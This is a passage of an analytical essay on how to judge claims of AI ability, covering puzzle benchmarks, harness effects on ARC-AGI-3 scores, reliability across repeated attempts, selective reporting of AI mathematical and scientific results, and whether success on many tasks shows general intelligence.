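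According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, with no explanation of the task. To make the comparison fairer, Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had been tested on.

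A handful of example sentences could hardly teach English agreement to a model that didn't know it, though they could teach a shortcut if they all followed the same pattern of singulars and plurals. The people had practised too, so the same concern applies to their results. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people are better at this task, but it doesn't establish that models are better, because the people never saw the most deeply nested sentences.

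### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of the answer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary and analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

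The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs need 255 moves and 15 discs need 32,767.

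Alex Lawsen objected in a published comment that the models might be able to work out the solution but lack the space to write it down. For 15 discs, he is clearly right. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. That is fewer than two tokens per move, and each move was a bracketed list of three numbers. The prompt also required the complete list of moves whenever the models explored a solution in their working, so they would have had to write it at least twice. Two copies would leave just under eight tokens per move with 12 discs, which is tight, but there is plenty of room with eight discs.

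Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of the paper, which leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, well within the limit. The first illegal or wrong move also came early, at around move 40 for eight discs and usually within about the first 100 moves for ten. Giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle made no meaningful difference, on this puzzle or on one about jumping checkers.

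Occasional mistakes at a constant rate don't explain Claude's failure on the eight-disc puzzles, even though one wrong move in 255 ruins the answer. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, which need 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95 per cent, it got each move right about 99.8 per cent of the time. At that rate it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disc puzzles, but its working contained almost no correct solutions. Mistakes per move must therefore have become much more common as the puzzles grew, which is a real weakness in carrying out a known procedure.

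*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether the length of the answer explains models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four discs and often making legal moves back and forth without getting anywhere. Working in instalments adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out each time how far through the procedure it is, but the length of the answer can't explain the failures at eight discs.

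### River crossings with no solution

Another of Apple's puzzles involved actors and their agents crossing a river in a boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original experiments included such cases, and no model could have succeeded on them, however well it reasoned.

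Shojaee and colleagues now report only cases with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding still holds because most of the models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They suggest that larger versions of this puzzle may be rare on the web, so few may have appeared in the training data. Familiarity would then be part of the explanation, as it was for ciphers and base 9.

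When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini only solvable cases, it handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. That case is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, without separating anyone from their agent. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings with no further planning. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, a case that most of Apple's models had failed. The prompts were nearly the same, so the difference probably lies in the model.

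The two sides also disagree about tools. Any of these models could have written a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow this, comparing their test to a maths exam in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can integrate by hand. The comparison is fair if the claim is about following a procedure step by step, but less so if it is about what problems a system can solve, since people use pencils and computers for long procedures too. Neither study had people write out 255 moves under the same conditions, so we don't know how unusual the models' failures were. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

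### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Harnesses were clearly important before Astra. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main theme of work on the ARC-AGI tests in 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a task using feedback. Some of these loops were built around commercial models that their users could not retrain.

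ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that takes many unnecessary actions before succeeding scores lower.

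OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries, and the model lost track of its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped entries with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, which suggests that although people can solve every game, a typical person doesn't solve all of them efficiently.

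ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September on unpublished games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. ARC Prize's provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. "Effort" in the table is the setting for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
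| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the results with the adapter, but it affects them greatly with the standard harness, where a little reasoning is worse than none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

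TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8.

The right score for Astra depends on the question. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same interface. The adapter score seems fairer for finding out whether Astra can learn these games, because human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. Lampinen's point about matched conditions applies here too. The adapter stores and condenses the model's own work, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies knowledge of the games.

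ARC Prize still keeps the standard harness because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. On that view, managing notes is part of the ability being tested, so the loss of private reasoning doesn't excuse a failure. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check how Astra uses it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the conditions.

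A more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG let Astra run its own code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to handle navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no way to run code.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, despite the score of 99.9 per cent. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond to the same action the same way every time, whereas much of the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games covers few of those skills.

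The result still refuted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that models would need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That is good evidence that it learns new games of this kind quickly once it starts playing. It doesn't settle whether Astra is intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the action count leaves out everything the model learned in training.

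### Once, half the time or four times in five

A model that can solve a task may succeed once in 20 attempts or nearly every time. A tester who only wants to know whether the model can solve it at all may accept a single success. In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi in 18.2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a set of ten would include at least one success about 87 per cent of the time. The model therefore appears much more capable when the tester allows ten attempts and counts any success than when the tester allows only one.

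A single success is weaker evidence of ability when the model could have reached it by luck. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. An eight-disc Tower of Hanoi is almost impossible to solve by luck, so one correct solution is much stronger evidence. In practice, someone must also identify the correct attempt. This is easy for the puzzle because a program can check the moves instantly, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which one to believe.

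Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can also hide differences between models. Shojaee and colleagues scored reasoning models and ordinary ones this way on a set of maths problems, allowing both the same total amount of text, and the two kinds did about equally well. A user who wanted one dependable answer might still have found them quite different.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The second figure is always shorter, because longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model manages eight-hour tasks half the time but only 90-minute tasks 80% of the time, a headline about "eight-hour tasks" would be accurate, but the 90-minute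 figure would be more useful to an employer who needs dependable work.

If a project has ten stages and every one must succeed, even a model that completes each stage 80 per cent of the time will finish the project only about 11 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per stage, it will finish about once in a thousand attempts. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than this, which is one reason to test whole projects instead of multiplying the scores for their parts.

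How reliably a model must succeed depends on what its success is meant to show. A single success is a sign of an ability if luck and recall can't explain it. A claim of human-level ability requires the model to succeed about as often as people do on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts.

### When every failure has an excuse

*GPT-3*, a blog post on how prompts affect the quality of the model's stories, says that if GPT-3 fails at a task, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Taken literally, this makes it impossible to show that a model can't do something, because there is always another prompt to try. But if no failure can count against the claim that a model has an ability, its successes don't support the claim either.

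The computer scientist Ernest Davis showed how to test such an excuse. When someone proposed a prompt that let GPT-3 reply "Yo be real" to nonsensical questions, Davis predicted that the model would also dismiss some sensible ones. He added three examples to help it and gave it the option of answering "I don't know". GPT-3 still dismissed three meaningful questions, and it said it didn't know the answers to several easy ones. Davis reported every question he had tried with his prompt. He also ran some of them with the original prompt, which didn't suggest "I don't know" as an answer, and the model got those wrong. So the added option had not stopped the model from answering those questions correctly. Davis's prediction could have failed, though this was a small, informal test of an early model.

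Before a test, people who disagree about a model's ability can settle on the model version, the harness, the tools, the length limit, the number of attempts and the score that would count as a failure. Those defending the model's ability should first have a fair chance to improve the prompt, using practice tasks and a fixed amount of time or money. The final test should then use tasks that nobody has used for tuning, because someone who tries 50 prompts and reports the best result is partly reporting luck.

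A defender who offers a new excuse for a model's failure should also predict what change would let the model succeed. If the excuse is the length of the answer, the model should succeed when it can answer in instalments, and if the excuse is poor counting, it should succeed when a program does the counting. The change must not contain the answer, and it should work on fresh tasks as well as on the one the model failed. Lawsen's explanation fails this test for towers of eight discs, at least with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's explanation of the low ARC-AGI-3 scores passed it, because the change that OpenAI had tried on public games also raised Astra's score on games that ARC Prize had held back.

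## What a single extraordinary result can show

In 2023, Bubeck said that it would be an unambiguous demonstration if a model proved theorems that no human knew how to prove. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publishing what it described as solutions to, or progress on, hundreds of open mathematical problems.

A result like that persuades people more than a benchmark score because they know what it would mean if a person had achieved it. Someone who proves a famous conjecture can usually also explain the proof, learn a neighbouring subject and plan a conference trip. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, suggests that success in a subject most people find very difficult may lend credence to the idea that models are close to AGI. This inference has the same weakness as the one from a law exam, because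 abilities that go together in people don't necessarily go together in a model.

### The attempts that nobody hears about

Anyone judging a startling result needs to ask whether it is correct, whether it is new, how much people contributed to it, and how many failed attempts went unreported. The failures are the easiest to overlook because the result itself contains no sign of them.

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each open problem of a certain kind. If a company gives it 200 such problems, it will solve four on average, and the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If the company announces only the solutions, outsiders can't tell its model from a far better one that solved four problems out of eight.

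When a model's failed proofs go unreported, outsiders can't estimate how often it succeeds, but a correct proof is still correct, and nobody writes a long one by luck. Unreported failures do more harm in fields where a wrong answer can pass for a right one. If 2 per cent of false hypotheses pass a first experiment by chance, a model that proposes 200 false hypotheses will produce about four false discoveries.

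*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) uses a template to show how little a bare claim of ability implies: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate. A single verified result can establish a claim of that form, but the interesting disagreements are about how many tools, tasks and fields it covers, how much expense and supervision the work requires, and how often the tools succeed.

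### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

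GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution himself. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the error. Someone had to search the literature, which GPT-5 had just done better than the person who maintained the list. Such searches are useful because a paper may solve a problem while describing it in entirely different words. The Decoder notes that the mathematician Terence Tao considers them the most immediate use of AI in his field. But the phrase "found solutions" can mean either recognising an existing proof or constructing a new one, and these are different achievements.

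### GPT-5 in the hands of experts

A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) presented case studies by researchers in mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences. Each researcher described a piece of work with GPT-5, including the help they gave the model and, where possible, the conversation itself. Bubeck and Eldan, who had both worked on the 2023 study of GPT-4, were by then at OpenAI.

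Bubeck's own case concerns gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper examined how large the steps can be while ensuring that no step brings a bigger improvement than the one before. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/L are safe in this sense, where L limits how fast the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/L are not always safe. A second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L are safe. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result. After 17 and a half minutes, it produced a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L, two thirds of the way from 1/L to the best possible result.

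This small experiment was unusually well controlled. Bubeck checked the proof himself. He chose a paper too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, read the model's reasoning to confirm that it had not searched the web, and found that the model's proof differed from the one in the paper's second version. He also says this was the first paper he tried, so he had no earlier failures to leave out. The result was modest, since he estimates that some experts would have needed hours and most a few days. Asking for an improvement also gave the model a small hint that one existed.

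The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it answered, wrongly, that there were none beyond trivial ones. In a new session he first gave it the simpler equation for flat space, which it solved, then the original equation again. This time it found the right symmetries in 18 minutes. Lupsasca argues convincingly that the formulas are too intricate to be a lucky guess. But he knew the first answer was wrong only because he had already worked out the right one. A physicist who didn't know the answer might have accepted the first one and stopped there.

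The collection's best results are four new results in mathematics, which the human authors verified. They include work on Erdős problems, this time with new solutions, and on the limits of online algorithms, which must make decisions before seeing all their input. Bubeck and colleagues call these contributions "modest in scope but profound in implication". They warn that GPT-5 can make mistakes confidently and defend them, and that its results may depend on small details of the prompts and be hard to reproduce. The cases are good evidence that an expert can get new mathematics out of GPT-5, but they can't show how often this happens, because researchers chose which cases to write up.

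### Questions fixed beforehand

A tester can prevent selective reporting by fixing the questions before any model sees them. *First Proof* (2026) did this in February with ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had solved each question but had not put the answer online, and they published the answers in encrypted form so that nobody could alter them afterwards. The questions covered only the last stage of research, after somebody has decided what to prove and which framework to use.

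OpenAI attempted all ten First Proof questions with an internal model and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct and accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, since five successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's researchers also sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning, so it didn't work entirely alone.

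The organisers set no rules for the first batch and graded nothing. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the organisers ran and graded four systems on ten new questions. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. Experts refereed the proofs for correctness and for how well they explained the argument.

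An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. OpenAI chose which results to announce in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the announcement a "flex" and pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

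Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a count of this kind in September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

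Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved five problems at least once. These are the counts for the five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
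| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A press release about these five solutions could truthfully have said that each cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The table also shows that a single success rate describes Astra badly. It solved two problems every time and three others less reliably, and every solution to those three cost more than the official $300. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. Its average chance of success on those attempts was probably below 2 per cent, because with a 2 per cent chance on each, it would have had only a 3 per cent chance of failing every time.

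The benchmark may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points, in 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, since it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite. Bloom also chose the problems for their importance, so they don't represent mathematics as a whole. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample from a collection of mathematicians' conjectures.

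### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof constructs a case in which this happens, with a smooth outside force acting on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

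OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes fairly fully how the model was used. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set their new model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of it worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. The agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, found the proof 88 hours after the start, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

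The number of failures is known in this case. OpenAI tried six Millennium problems and solved one, and the researcher Noam Brown said the company had not expected to solve any, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). People also contributed considerably, although OpenAI doesn't describe them supplying any mathematics. They chose which problem deserved the effort and which ideas to share, and they had heard a rumour that such problems might be within reach.

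It is less clear whether the work was entirely new to the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

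OpenAI recognises that the two were first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Its own agents solved the version without an outside force, using what it says is a very different proof. OpenAI also says the pair did not have a proof for Navier–Stokes. If so, the model could not have copied the final result from them, though absorbing some of their ideas might have given it a valuable start.

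Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports the problem as solved. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so official recognition can't come before late 2028. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. The Lean check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the official problem.

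### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. People therefore steered this work much less than the Navier–Stokes proof, and the average result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

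A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean check. Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

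Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, but this is only a rough guide. A group can contain several results, and OpenAI published those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because those problems are so specific or contradict what experts believed. A model that picks its own problems may pick ones it can solve. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge this.

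Bloom's list offers a partial check, because he fixed it before the release and OpenAI had no influence over it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from the October release. Astra had solved two of the same problems under the official rules weeks earlier. The budgets and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the later solutions are strong evidence that the unreleased model can solve difficult problems chosen by someone else.

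### An enzyme system and its discoverers

Anthropic claimed on 23 September that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

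Scientists already knew about the enzyme. Anthropic believes Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the extra protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Nobody knows what the system does, and no other scientists had reviewed the preprint when Anthropic announced it.

An expert at the University of Copenhagen then said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the group's work. He doubted that Claude had made the discovery on its own, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute appears unresolved.

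A model may have learned of an unpublished finding from its users, and a literature search can't detect this kind of contamination. Anthropic could check whether the group's conversations entered Claude's training data, or repeat the search with a model that finished training before the group began to share its work. Outsiders can't do either. Independent discovery is quite possible, since anyone who looks at the DNA can find the repeats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were close to the same idea. That would also make the finding less extraordinary. Until someone establishes where the idea came from, the enzyme is much weaker evidence of originality than a checked proof of an open problem.

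### Search, recombination and breadth

The verified proofs refute the literal form of some critics' claim that language models only repeat what they have read. Astra proved problem 126 on Bloom's list in all four attempts, and it could not have recited a proof because nobody had written one down. The likelihood ratio against pure recall is very large, even after allowing for the chance that Bloom had overlooked an old paper. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics.

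A more careful critic may say that the models search very quickly and recombine known techniques, and there is some evidence for this. The Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 agents, and the enzyme work went through more genes in a day than a person could in weeks. Bubeck judged GPT-5's proof about step sizes to be a more standard variant of the proof he had given it, whereas the human authors' better result needed a clever weighting of inequalities.

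Speed alone can't explain the results, however. OpenAI says that the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. At roughly 800 tokens a page, that is enough for about a million complete drafts of the 165-page proof. With a million drafts, a blind search could try every combination of choices at only 20 two-way forks in the argument, and a proof of that length surely has far more. The agents could save effort by abandoning bad drafts early, but only if they could recognise them. The search must have been well guided, and in a human mathematician we would call that guidance judgement.

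Human research also involves a lot of recombination. Mathematicians look for a known lemma that fits, try a method from a neighbouring field, and discard most of what they try. If recombination disqualifies a model's proof as a sign of intelligence, it disqualifies many published papers too. A critic can still argue that in the most admired work, people introduce new concepts or pose new questions, and *First Proof* deliberately leaves that part of research out. If the model did pose some of the problems behind the 722 manuscripts, those results would be the ones to examine for this kind of originality.

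None of this establishes breadth, because a system that was brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at everything else would produce the same proofs. Deep Blue and AlphaFold showed that a machine can surpass people in one field and do nothing in others. We should also expect language models to pull ahead in mathematics, because a program can check a proof in a way that it can't check a legal strategy or a plan for a school. During training, developers can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward every proof that passes the check. When the model is in use, the same check filters out its failures, so even a model that is usually wrong can deliver only correct proofs.

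Defenders can answer that these models are not specialised mathematical programs. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, which accepts any kind of question, from Google's AlphaEvolve, which works on search problems where a program can score each candidate solution. The same GPT-5 that improved the step-size theorem also suggested a mechanism for an unexplained laboratory result in immunology. That suggestion is evidence of breadth, but the theorem would be just as impressive without it.

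## Whether success on many tasks shows one general ability

A model that proves theorems very well may be mediocre at everything else, so an argument for general intelligence needs success on many kinds of task. Such an argument can still fail if the tasks are too few or too similar to represent everything a general intelligence should be able to do. It can also fail if the model succeeds by using many separate abilities instead of one general ability, as a hospital can treat both broken legs and eye infections because it employs different doctors.

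### Which tasks would be enough

Nobody can test every task, so testers have to choose, and they can easily choose tasks that favour the result they expect. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced this risk in 2025 by basing their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from human psychology. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The test covers ten broad abilities. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if it is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult.

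A list of abilities made for people may still have gaps when it is used to test a machine. Psychologists arrived at the hierarchy by studying how people differ, and such data hardly reveal an ability that everyone has to about the same degree, even though a machine might lack it.

A total score can also hide gaps. If the ten abilities are weighted equally, a model with full marks on eight and zero on two scores 80 per cent, the same as a model that scores 80 per cent on each. GPT-4 kept nothing from one session to the next, so it would have scored poorly on any test of long-term memory, however good its other results were.

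One could instead require a minimum score on every ability, which would expose gaps that a total conceals. Brockman seemed to have something like this in mind before Astra's release. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his prediction that AGI would still be "jagged" but would have a floor, and could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Applied strictly, though, a minimum would wrongly imply that a blind person, who scores zero on every visual test, lacks general intelligence. A zero should count most heavily when many other tasks depend on the missing ability, as they do on memory.

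### Ten tasks and a bet

A different approach is to list hard, varied tasks from ordinary and professional life. In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet about ten such tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that AI systems being able to do eight of the ten by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The table groups the tasks in their original order.

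| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write brief biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
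| The best humans | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robot hardware.

The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have completed only six tasks, and an ordinary adult would complete four at most. Even four is generous, since few adults could write an obituary for the New York Times. This would be a serious flaw if failing the test counted against general intelligence, but Marcus and Brundage say only that passing would be strong evidence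 for it. Similarly, running a marathon is good evidence that someone is fit, though plenty of fit people can't run one.

A more serious weakness of their list is that some tasks resemble one another. A system that can follow a novel can probably follow a film if it can also process pictures and sound, and writing a prize-winning book takes some of the same skills as writing a screenplay. Eight successes would therefore be fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence.

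The bet's rules on preparation also bear on whether the successes have a common source. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but people may adapt a system to a task at a reasonable cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage justify this by noting that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without having seen a film, which is fair. But if engineers spend ten weeks preparing a model to write legal briefs, its success is weaker evidence of a general ability than if it had written them from a prompt alone.

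On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called the post very tentative, and he did not say which tasks AI systems had failed and which nobody had given them. Several of the ten tasks would take a long time to judge, and the rules allow the panel months to decide.

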